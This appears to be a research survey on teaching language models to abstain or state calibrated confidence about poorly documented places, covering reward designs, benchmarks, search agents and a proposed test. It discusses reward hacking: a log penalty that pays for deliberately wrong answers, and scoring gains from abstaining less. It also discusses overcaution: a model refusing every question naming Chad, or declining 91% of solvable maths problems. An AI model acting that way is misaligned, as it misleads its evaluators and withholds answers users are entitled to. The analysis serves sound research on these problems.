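Abstention is all or nothing, while stated confidence lets each user decide what level of risk to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write a confidence $q$ beside each answer. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals

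$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties for bad forecasts lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores about −0.31 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. The model would therefore score higher by giving deliberately wrong answers, particularly about places where its best answer usually has little chance of being right.

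Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the background paragraphs removed. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, their new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. The model trained for correctness alone had an AUROC of 0.50, and its calibration error equalled its error rate, so it must have claimed nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. The paper cites similar findings for other reasoning models, including findings by Kirichenko and others (2025).

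On six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.46 and 0.50 for the ordinary reward. The skill partly transferred, but the error was seven times as large as on the familiar kind of question. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) follows up this work and replaces the single right-or-wrong outcome with a target based on entropy, a measure of spread.

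### Training on facts about cities

All of these methods use general questions. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on places. It uses multiple-choice questions about cities, written from two public map databases. One question asks for a point of interest in Beijing and offers Silver Spoon Cafe, which a language model invented, Haidian Library, which is real, and "neither". Others ask which roads meet or how land is used. Each city has 2,100 questions.

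The team then trained models on true and false statements from the same sources. Their method, DynamicKTO, makes true statements more likely and false ones less likely. The setting that controls how far the model can drift from its original behaviour differs for each type of fact: whether a place exists, how places relate to each other, and what attributes they have. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 35% to 49% on the benchmark, while the best fixed setting reached 37%. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, fell by about 5 points.

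This training teaches facts rather than abstention. The improvement was measured on a version of the benchmark with a "Cannot Determine" option, which evidently earns no credit. The models that chose it most often lost the most in the rankings. A model could therefore improve its score just by abstaining less, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues warn about. Llama 3.1 405B generated the false place names for both training and testing, so a trained model may also have learned to recognise their style. Recognising that style can't explain the whole gain, because scores also rose from 28% to 46% on attributes, where the wrong options contain no invented names.

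Wang and colleagues also tested seven untrained models on Cairo, Kabul and Sucre in Bolivia, and concluded that models hallucinate more about underrepresented places. The averages of their published scores give weaker support for this:

| City | Average of seven models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% |
| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% |
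| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% |

New York is clearly ahead, but London comes last and Sucre is level with Beijing. One plausible reason is that few people write about an individual café or side street, even in London, so questions this detailed are hard everywhere. A smaller city's map may also contain a larger share of well-known places. The team didn't report results for trained models in Cairo, Kabul or Sucre, so we don't know how much the training helps there.

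### Checking an answer in other languages

Two methods make a model abstain by comparing its outputs in several languages, without changing its parameters. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the model proposes an answer and then criticises it in three languages related to that of the question. The model reads the criticisms, judges whether the answer is true or false, and abstains if false.

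The team measured how often the model correctly decided to keep a right answer or withhold a wrong one. On exam questions in seven South Asian languages, GPT-4 decided correctly 67.8% of the time with criticism in related languages, 63.1% with criticism in randomly chosen languages and 61.7% with criticism in English alone. In a separate comparison, choosing languages by shared culture worked better than choosing them by grammar or ancestry.

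*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) translates a question into six languages, collects the model's answers, translates them back and abstains if they are not similar enough. The best score rose from 0.245 to 0.420 for Bengali but fell from 0.390 to 0.294 for Yoruba, probably because the translation system handles Yoruba poorly.

The Bengali gain overstates the benefit of the method. Duwal multiplies the share of correct decisions by the answer rate, and this score can rise even if the model abstains at random. A model that is right 24.5% of the time and withholds a random quarter of its answers would score about 0.28. Each language also had only 200 questions.

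Both studies used translated exam questions, so they provide evidence about languages, not places. Their methods could still help with facts tied to a region. If a model learned about a custom only from Malay text, criticism in Malay or Indonesian might reveal an error that criticism in English would miss. If it never learned the fact, its answers may differ between languages, and the model would correctly abstain. Neither method would detect a false claim that the model repeats in every language.

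### Refusing at the name of a poor country

A model trained to abstain on questions about places might learn to refuse whenever a question names a poor country, because that is easier than learning which facts it lacks.

Suppose a developer trains a model with TruthRL's rewards on 100 questions about France, of which it can answer 80, and 100 about Chad, of which it can answer 30. Three policies would earn these total rewards:

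| Policy | France | Chad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | −40 | 20 |
| Answer about France, refuse all questions about Chad | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Abstain only when the answer would be wrong | 80 | 30 | 110 |

Refusing every question about Chad gains 40 of the 90 points that perfect abstention would add, and the model only has to detect one word. With a penalty of 3 for mistakes, this shortcut gains 180 of 270 points, so a stricter penalty rewards it more. The developer would see fewer wrong answers overall, but users would lose all 30 right answers about Chad, including easy ones such as the name of its capital, and would still get 20 wrong answers about France.

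When Wei and colleagues tested their version of R-Tuning on school mathematics, the model abstained on 91% of the problems, although it solved 83% without this training. It had apparently learned to decline questions unlike those it knew from training, whether or not it could answer them. The model trained with TruthRL avoided this, abstaining on 3% and answering 85% correctly. Llama 3.2 3B may be reacting to a country's name in a similar way when it refuses to answer as a North Korean.

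### Mixing known and unknown questions within each country

A developer could make the country's name useless as a shortcut by balancing the training data. None of the studies above tried this, so the following procedure is only a proposal:

1. Write questions from the same templates for every country, on topics from politics to official statistics.
2. Let the model answer each question ten times without search. Mark the question as known if nearly all the answers are right and as unknown if nearly all are wrong.
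3. Keep equal numbers of known and unknown questions for each country, and for each topic as far as possible.
4. Train with separate rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers, and repeat the second step at intervals.

In the example, the developer would keep 20 known and 20 unknown questions about France, and 30 of each about Chad. Refusing all the questions about Chad would then earn the same reward as answering them all, so the model could increase its reward only by distinguishing the known questions from the unknown ones.

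Balancing known and unknown questions only within each country might create a new shortcut. If a model knows African politics far better than official statistics, as Claude Opus 5 does, most of the known questions about Chad would be about politics and most of the unknown ones would be about statistics. The model could then learn to refuse any question that asks for a number. Balancing every topic within every country would prevent this, but some combinations would have almost no known questions or almost no unknown ones. The developer would have to write harder political questions and find statistics the model knows.

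The balanced data would also hide a real difference, because an answer about Chad is more likely to be wrong. A model trained on half known and half unknown questions for every country could end up equally confident about both countries. The developer could correct this by calibrating the trained model's confidence on an ordinary, unbalanced sample of questions about each country.

Checking the answers takes the most work, because someone has to establish the right answer to every question, including region-embedded ones for which a local-language source may be the only record. Questions that the model answers correctly some of the time can still be used with the confidence reward of Damani and colleagues, which can teach a model to report 40% confidence when it is right 40% of the time.

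### Whether general training transfers to places

If abstention is a general skill, a developer might not need questions about Chad at all. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" because their method also worked on a set of questions outside its training data. TruthRL gives stronger evidence. After training on CRAG alone, Llama 3.1 8B's share of wrong closed-book answers fell on three other sets:

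| Test questions | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.2% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| HotpotQA | 53.9% | 18.9% | 34.0% | 33.2% |
| MuSiQue | 64.7% | 16.0% | 10.5% | 8.2% |

The model lost few of its correct answers even on MuSiQue, where it had previously answered only a tenth of the questions correctly. This is encouraging for thinly covered places, where a model also can't answer most questions correctly.

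But these tests compare datasets rather than places. All three datasets are in English and draw on Wikipedia, and MuSiQue is hard mainly because each question combines several facts. A model may learn to abstain when it can't complete a chain of reasoning, yet still answer a simple question about a Murut custom by describing a neighbouring group's custom. None of these studies compares abstention on well-covered and thinly covered places before and after training, so they don't show whether learning to abstain carries over to questions about thinly covered places.

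The training should transfer at least somewhat, since it can build on signals that respond to several kinds of unfamiliar names. Transfer will probably be weakest when the model recognises the place but doesn't know the fact, or confidently holds a false belief, because those signals then give little warning.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

A model that is 60% sure of an answer can hedge instead of stating it flatly or abstaining. Hedging helps only if the answers the model words less confidently are in fact right less often. A developer could group phrases by how certain they sound to readers, measure how often the model is right when it uses each group, and train it to choose the group that fits its calibrated confidence. "I think it is seven days" would then indicate a lower chance of being right than "It is definitely seven days".

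A model can also hedge by being less specific. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, "sometime in autumn" may be a better answer than an exact date the model is unsure of. Similarly, a model might know that the Murut Tahol mourn longer for a man than for a woman but not know the number of days. A benchmark that accepts only the exact number would give no credit for the partial answer, and so would discourage a useful response.

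Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how well the certainty models express matches their accuracy. They prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to include an expression of certainty in their answers to 7,494 exam questions, in five languages. Human raters judged how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings judged the Llama models'. Of the answers worded with strong certainty, 15% of GPT-4o's and 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's were wrong. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful.

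The wording of confidence also followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Yet the questions were the same in every language, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 77% in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin. A user comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the model knew much more in Mandarin.

### How far people rely on confident wording

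The second part of the study is closer to geography. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people some of the 60 hardest geography questions from a trivia site, such as the capital of Kiribati. Each came with the beginning of a model's reply, for instance "I think it's…", but not the answer itself. The participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The team multiplied the rate at which people relied on strongly worded replies by the rate at which such replies were wrong:

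| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Combined risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Combined risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The combined figures are estimates because they pair people's reliance on models for geography questions with the models' errors on exam questions. Models could be wrong far more often about thinly covered places. If strongly worded answers about local culture were wrong as often as most models' high-confidence answers on *MSQA* (50 to 80%), the combined risk in English would be 33 to 53%.

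More hedging would not necessarily solve this. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but participants also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, presumably because people use such phrases out of politeness. A developer who tuned the wording on English readers would therefore misjudge how Japanese readers interpret it. The study covers only widely spoken languages, so the effect of a hedge in Khmer or Yoruba would have to be tested separately.

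Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied more on plain statements than on emphatic ones. Models seldom express doubt unless prompted, so they default to the style people rely on most. Adding "I think" to every answer about Sabah would not help, because users could not tell which answers to check. A model has to hedge according to the fact, for example by naming the state Tenom is in without qualification but marking its number of primary schools as a guess.

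## Searching when the model's own knowledge is thin

A model with a search tool could look up the number of primary schools in Tenom instead of guessing. But it must first detect that its own knowledge is insufficient, or it will answer without searching. It must then check whether the results contain the answer, and abstain if they don't.

### Deciding when to search

Let $p_0$ be the chance that a model answers a question correctly from memory, $p_s$ the chance that it does so after searching, and $c$ the cost of the search in time and money, expressed on the same scale. Searching is worthwhile if

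$$p_s - p_0 > c$$

Most methods estimate only $p_0$. Some use popularity thresholds, which base the estimate on how well known the names in the question are, and others search whenever the model's confidence is low. A confidence rule fails if the model is overconfident. On *MSQA*, most models gave many wrong answers with stated confidence above 90%, and a rule that searched only below that level would never check them.

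*SAAS* (2026) instead describes a training method in which the current model attempts questions both with and without search, so the comparison stays up to date as the model learns. The difference between the two success rates estimates $p_s - p_0$, and the method uses this estimate to discourage unnecessary searches.

A developer could make the model search every time, but it may then abstain less often when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. Correct abstentions on the unanswerable half fell by six or seven points, to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. For the other eight, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

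Thinly covered places are a difficult case because $p_s$ is often low as well as $p_0$. Training data and search engines both draw on the web, so a place with little text in one will usually have little in the other. Search should help most with facts that are online in a form that models learn poorly, such as a table in a PDF.

### How much search helps with local questions

Chen and colleagues ran a standard web search for the *MSQA* questions and gave several models the results before they answered. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%.

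The team also compared retrieval with translation, without naming the model it used:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| Question translated into English | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Translation alone helped almost as much as retrieval, and combining them added nothing. Both may have helped with the same questions, perhaps ones whose answers the models had learned but could not recall in the original language. The scores can't confirm this because they don't show which answers improved. The retrieval prompt required a direct answer, with no option to abstain, so the experiment did not test whether models recognised useless results.

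On *LOCALBENCH*, Gao and colleagues report that search raised Gemini's accuracy on narrative questions about US counties by 13.6 points and lowered the GPT series' accuracy by 11.4. The Gemini figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the gain was 4.3 points. The GPT figure comes from a single model, GPT-4.1. The published accuracies and answer rates imply the following results:

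| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 53.0% | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 57.3% | 7.1% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 34.9% | 8.3% | 38% |

Of GPT-4.1's loss, 7.1 points came from more abstentions and the other 4.3 from more wrong answers. The answers it did give also became less reliable, so it was not just declining questions it would have got wrong. Gemini abstained about as often, but its wrong answers fell by 12.6 points. The pattern reversed on numerical questions, where search raised GPT-4.1's score from 6.2% to 15.5% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 12.8%.

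*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did much worse at fact-checking when they had access to Wikipedia. The test used 600 claims from news reports, half true and half false, with 100 from each of six world regions. Three models labelled each claim "true", "false" or "unclear", first from memory and then with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages.

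| Model | Right | Wrong | "Unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390 | 26 | 184 |
| GPT-4o with Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 509 | 42 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 493 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.8%, entirely because it answered "unclear" more often, which Coelho and colleagues counted as a mistake. Its wrong verdicts fell from 26 to 7, too few to make up for the 193 right verdicts it lost. The claims predated the end of the models' training data, so the models may have memorized many of them, while Wikipedia often has nothing about an individual news claim. GPT-4o and Claude seem to have withdrawn correct answers because they found no support for them.

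GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43% to 19% on African claims and from 75% to 52% on North American ones. The paper concludes that Wikipedia widened the gap between the Global North and the Global South. This holds for Claude, whose gap grew from 14 to 29 points, but GPT-4o's gap stayed at 19. When the models received the article that a claim came from, all three were right on at least 97% of claims in every region, so they could use the evidence once they had it.

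Those models date from 2024, but a newer one also gained little from search in a 2026 test. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked models to name restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. Without search, 24.3% of the names from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched no real venue nearby. Search lowered this rate significantly in only two of the five cities. The neighbourhoods with the highest rates were largely the same with and without search (the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.88). Across the five models tested, invented names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews.

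The prompt required exactly ten names, so a model that found only six real restaurants could not stop there. When the team supplied a list of 100 real venues to choose from, the models invented almost none. For a thinly covered place, a verified local database may therefore help more than a general web search.

### Why searches fail

Rewording a query doesn't help if no search engine has indexed the page. Gao and colleagues note that county newsletters and local forums are often unindexed, and that some local answers require combining figures from several reports.

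In other cases the source exists in a language the model didn't search. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that require evidence in at least two languages. For example, to identify one town, an agent (a model that can search repeatedly) has to find a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. Ten recent models answered between 33.8% and 69.7% of the tasks correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest.

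In 65.7% of the errors that the team could classify, the agent failed before it had searched or opened a page in every necessary language. Only 5.8% of errors came from using just English or the language of the prompt. More often, agents tried an unhelpful language (22.2%) or stopped after finding only some of the right ones (37.8%). These puzzles are difficult, whereas a question about Murut customs may need only one search in Malay. Still, current agents do switch languages, so they may be able to find more than the small gains on *MSQA* suggest.

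Even without a language barrier, a model may overlook local sources. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared four language models with search engines in nine countries. For local users searching in their own language, all four models used a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine did. This finding does not show whether the models' answers were less accurate.

A search can also return pages about a better-known place with the same name. Xie and colleagues give "What is the capital of Georgia?" as an example of a question with missing context, since Georgia is both a country and a US state. Search finds good pages about both, but the pages can't show which one the user means. On questions with missing context, models correctly abstained or asked for clarification 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. The problem is probably worse when one place is obscure,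 because pages about Lima, Peru, could easily crowd out those about Lima, Ohio. None of these studies counted such mix-ups.

Finally, a model may find the evidence but misuse it. Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven gains on *MSQA* to this and to sparse sources, but don't measure how much each contributes. This was rare in *CocoonBench*, where 1.9% of the classified errors came after the agent had seen strong evidence for the answer.

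Misuse is more common when sources conflict. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the true source in place. Small open-weight models switched to the false claim on 58 to 73% of the questions they had answered correctly before. Usually they had not retrieved the true source, because the copies filled the top results and the models stopped searching. In a comparison of three models, they switched 25 to 34% of the time when they had retrieved the true source and 70 to 85% when they had not. A wrong date for Tenom's town hall, copied from one travel site to another, could push the district's own record out of the top results in the same way.

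### Whether a failed search is a useful sign

Search engines nearly always return something, so a failed search usually means useless results. Models can recognise these, at least in easy cases. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, replaced search results with paragraphs about unrelated questions. The seven agents they tested called these results useless 97 to 100% of the time. A page about a neighbouring district would be harder to recognise as useless.

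The agents seldom acted on this judgment. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Instructions in the prompt helped only partly. A rule enforced by the surrounding software worked for every model. After five consecutive useless results, it blocked further searches and let the agent only answer.

A failed search also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, so a system that always abstained after one would lose some right answers. When the software forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer from memory after five useless results, the model got 114 of 284 questions right. Without that rule, it answered only one of them.

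The fact-checking results show roughly how closely failed searches follow coverage. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o gave only 7 wrong verdicts and was right on 19 of the 100 African claims, so it must have called at least 74 of them "unclear", compared with at most 48 for North America. An "unclear" verdict was therefore at least 1.5 times as likely for an African claim as for a North American one, and at least twice as likely with Claude. A single "unclear" verdict is still weak evidence that a place is thinly covered, because searches often failed for North America too.

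A failed search would be more informative if the agent had first tried the local language, alternative spellings and the name of the surrounding state. If searches in both English and Malay find nothing about Tenom's schools, a bad query is less likely to be the reason. The agent could then use its own confidence to decide whether to answer from memory or abstain. These studies did not test that combination on questions about places.

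### Training agents to abstain after a failed search

Many agents hardly change their behaviour when the evidence is missing. When Yang and colleagues deleted the passage containing the answer, every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often. Training Qwen2.5-7B with rewards only for correct answers cut its abstention rate on such questions from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

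They propose a reward of 1 for a right answer backed by the retrieved source, a smaller reward for a right answer without that source, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Abstaining earns 1 if they have deleted the evidence and 0 if it is available. Once an agent has found the source, the size of the penalty determines how confident it should be before answering, as in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule.

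Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, instead give a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions. In their best-performing version, abstaining earns $1 - p^{0.2}$, where $p$ is the fraction of earlier attempts at the question that the model got right, before a correction for abstaining too often or too rarely overall. The reward is about 0.04 for a question the model got right 80% of the time and 0.37 for one it got right 10% of the time. On questions that require several searches, the method raised the share of attempted questions answered correctly from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

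Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that such training could make agents refuse more questions about minority cultures, since models have usually done worse on them. An agent might also learn to give up on a question about Tenom before searching in Malay, because abstaining takes less work. Yang and colleagues counter this by giving the agent a bonus for retrieving relevant pages, whether it then answers or abstains.

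## How to test whether a model knows its geographic limits

To tell whether training or search has improved abstention, a developer needs a test that shows where a model abstains and whether it should have. Several abstention tests exist, but most use questions that nobody could answer, and hardly any report results by place.

### What existing tests measure

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 English questions from 20 datasets. Each question is labeled for whether a model should abstain. The main score is recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. Two models trained to reason step by step answered slightly more questions correctly than the models they were built from, but abstained much less. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 for a version of Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.71 to 0.43 for a version of Qwen2.5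 32B.

In the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, a model should abstain when nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer is a matter of opinion, or a necessary detail is missing. It should also abstain when the answer has changed since the models were trained, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing for a gap in one model's knowledge. The length of Murut mourning has a documented answer, so an honest "I don't know" would count as a mistake under these rules. One dataset has a geographic part, but its questions, like the one about the motorway speed limit, leave out the country. The paper reports results by dataset and by reason for abstaining, but not by place.

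In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 867 answerable questions from public question sets and 213 questions they constructed to have no supported answer. Some of the constructed questions are about invented things, some state a link that no source supports, and some leave out a necessary detail. The results cover five subjects, including medicine and science, but no places. The guess rates below are calculated from the published counts.

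| Model | Abstained on constructed questions | Real questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 48% | 46% | 6% | 89% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 94% | 44% | 52% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 34% | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 41% | 58% | under 1% | over 99% |

The benchmark's main score ranks Qwen3.5-9B first and Mistral second. Both abstained on more than nine in ten constructed questions, but when they failed to answer a real question correctly, they had nearly always guessed instead of abstaining. The true guessing rates may be somewhat lower, because some real questions were multiple choice, which encourages guessing, and the grading accepted only listed wordings. Even so, abstaining on constructed questions is poor evidence that a model will abstain on real ones.

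One reason may be that the constructed questions look different from the real ones. A simple classifier trained on 120 questions, using only their letters and words, told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.98. A model could therefore have learned to abstain based on a question's style. A test built from invented towns could have the same weakness.

HalluLens comes closer to reporting results by place, because Bang and colleagues grouped their invented examples by how often books mention the city or country. In their appendix, models accepted the most invented examples for places mentioned moderately often, so the opposite statement in the main text is probably a mistake. Each city or country has only about ten invented examples, which is too few to support results for individual places.

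The HalluLens test on real facts has a more useful format. It generates 5,000 new questions for each run, sorts them into ten levels by how central the source page is in Wikipedia, and separately reports refusals, errors among attempted answers, and correct answers. Llama and Claude models refused more often at the hardest level, while GPT-4o seldom refused at any level. A geographic test could use the same format, with places sorted by coverage.

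In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models on one region, the Arctic. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers, each in two versions. One includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Both let the model abstain. With the right answer present, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

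Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present. But a model should abstain on both versions of a question if it doesn't know the finding, and only on the version without the right answer if it does. The small rise in abstentions when the right answer is missing could therefore mean that the models seldom knew the findings, or that they knew them and picked a wrong option anyway. The study also has no second region for comparison, so the results don't show whether the Arctic is unusual.

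Three other studies report related results, but none shows, country by country, whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) compares well-represented subject areas with under-represented ones. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports the share of replies without a concrete answer by language, from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew. The *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* ranks countries, but by how often one model said it had no data or supplied a number or fact.

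### Why a pooled score misleads

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to every answer about France and gets 90 of 100 right, then gives 0.3 to every answer about Chad and gets 30 of 100 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.81, but within each country its AUROC is 0.5, as in the earlier example of France and Sabah. Its confidence scores reflect its lower accuracy on Chad but don't distinguish its right answers about Chad from its wrong ones.

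AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, so one can split the pooled score by country. Let $R_r$ be the number of right answers about region $r$, $W_s$ the number of wrong answers about region $s$, and $R$ and $W$ the totals. Let $A_{rs}$ be the AUROC for right answers about $r$ against wrong answers about $s$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{r,s} \frac{R_r W_s}{R\,W}\,A_{rs}$$

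The example has 120 right and 80 wrong answers, which make 9,600 pairs:

| Right answer about | Wrong answer about | Pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Chad | 6,300 | 1.0 |
| France | France | 900 | 0.5 |
| Chad | Chad | 2,100 | 0.5 |
| Chad | France | 300 | 0.0 |

Two thirds of the pairs compare a right answer about France with a wrong one about Chad, and the model ranks all of those correctly just by placing answers about the better-documented country higher. Only 31% of the pairs compare a right and a wrong answer about the same country.

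Another model could have the same accuracy in each country as the model that only recognises countries, but be confident in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones in both France and Chad. Its AUROC would be 0.80 within each country and overall, so its pooled score would be slightly lower than the other model's. It would still be far more useful in Chad. If it gave only its confident answers, users would get 38 answers, of which 24 would be right. A threshold on the other model's confidence would let through either all 100 answers, 70 of them wrong, or none.

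Recognising an obscure country is still useful because it can trigger a search or a warning, so a test should report discrimination between countries and within them separately. The same problem can occur with topics. A model with high confidence about Chadian politics and low confidence about all Chadian statistics could have a high AUROC within Chad, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the statistics it has learned from those it hasn't. Where there are enough questions, the test should also measure AUROC within each topic.

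### A proposed design

The following test is a proposal that combines parts of existing studies. Nobody has run it as a whole. It covers many countries and has five parts:

| Part | Example | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| The same relation in every country | In which year did this district get its own council? | Thin coverage from a hard type of question |
| Several levels | Malaysia, Sabah, Tenom | Knowledge of a country from knowledge of its districts |
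| Invented places beside real, obscure ones | The same question about a district that doesn't exist | Recognising a name from knowing a fact |
| Region-agnostic controls | What is the square root of 144? | Lack of local knowledge from poor language skills or general caution |
| Two languages | English and Malay | Effects of place from effects of language |

For the first part, Afolabi and colleagues offer a tested method. In their extension to 54 African countries, a program fetched the statistics from international databases, so no model could invent an answer. They used the same source for each indicator in every country, because official sources disagree, and dropped questions with missing values. Their comparison of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States also shows why it helps to include two well-covered countries. Average accuracy on the British and American questions differed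 by about a point at most in each of the five languages tested, so the 30-point gap to Nigeria in English is unlikely to be noise.

A test with only questions about statistics would be too narrow, since models answer those poorly almost everywhere. It should also cover institutions, local history and customs, using topics that apply in most societies, such as how long a family mourns. People who know the place have to write the questions about customs, because many of the answers exist only in local sources.

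Test writers should also choose places of similar population, because administrative units vary in size between countries. A French commune may have a few hundred inhabitants, while a Malaysian district may have tens of thousands.

The test writers then pair each real, obscure district with an invented one, whose name combines parts of real local names. Bang and colleagues had three models from different companies invent names together, because models often recognise their own inventions. The test writers should also check that the names are unused. When Jung and Gonen rechecked a subset of their invented items, a web search suggested that 4.6% existed, and 6.9% had spelling variants in the corpus. For districts, an official register is more reliable. The test writers can also train a simple text classifier to separate the real questions from the invented ones. If the classifier can tell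 them apart, a model could use the same clues, so the questions need rewriting.

Questions that don't depend on region test whether a model can work in Malay at all. A few other questions should name a place without requiring any knowledge of it, such as "A bus leaves Tenom at 9:00 and arrives at 11:30. How long is the trip?" A model that declines to answer this is reacting to the name or the language, so its abstentions on other questions about Tenom are weaker evidence that it recognises when it lacks facts.

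Asking each question in two languages matters because training on a language can change how readily a model abstains in that language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. Under a prompt that raised abstention in every model, a Llama model adapted to Greek abstained most in Greek and also declined more solvable problems in that language. If a model abstains more in Malay than in English on the same facts about Sabah, the language is a more likely cause than a gap in its knowledge of Sabah.

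### Deciding which facts are outside coverage

Researchers should choose the questions before any model answers them, for instance by drawing districts at random from official registers. Selecting questions because models fail them would exaggerate overconfidence, as probably happened with *MSQA*. The test would also reflect the particular knowledge gaps of the models used to select the questions.

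Corpus counts can then show how often each place is mentioned, independently of any model's answers. Jung and Gonen chose rare names with at most 15 matches in their corpus and common names with at least 500. OLMo-7B was trained on that corpus, so the counts describe its training data, but they are only an estimate for other models. A count of a district's name also doesn't show whether the corpus contains the fact in question.

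To test what a particular model knows, researchers can ask each question repeatedly, in several wordings and both languages, and require an answer each time. They can count a question as known if the model nearly always answers it correctly, and as unknown if it never does. Ten failures are fairly weak evidence that a question is unknown. If the chance of a right answer is $p$, the chance of ten failures is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 26%. Thirty failures lower that limit to about 10%.

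The attempts used to label a question as unknown must be separate from the replies that the test scores. If the same replies are used for both, accuracy on unknown questions is zero by construction. A model can also repeatedly fail to recall a fact that was in its training data, so researchers should report repeated failures next to the corpus count.

For a small district, a published answer key could become one of the few texts on the web that state the fact being tested, and the next generation of models might learn it from there. At least part of the test should therefore stay private or, like the questions in HalluLens, change with each run.

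### What to report for each region

The test needs two runs. In the first, the model must answer every question and state its confidence, so that evaluators can compute an AUROC within each country. In the second, it may abstain. Comparing the runs shows which questions the model abstained on after answering them correctly in the first run.

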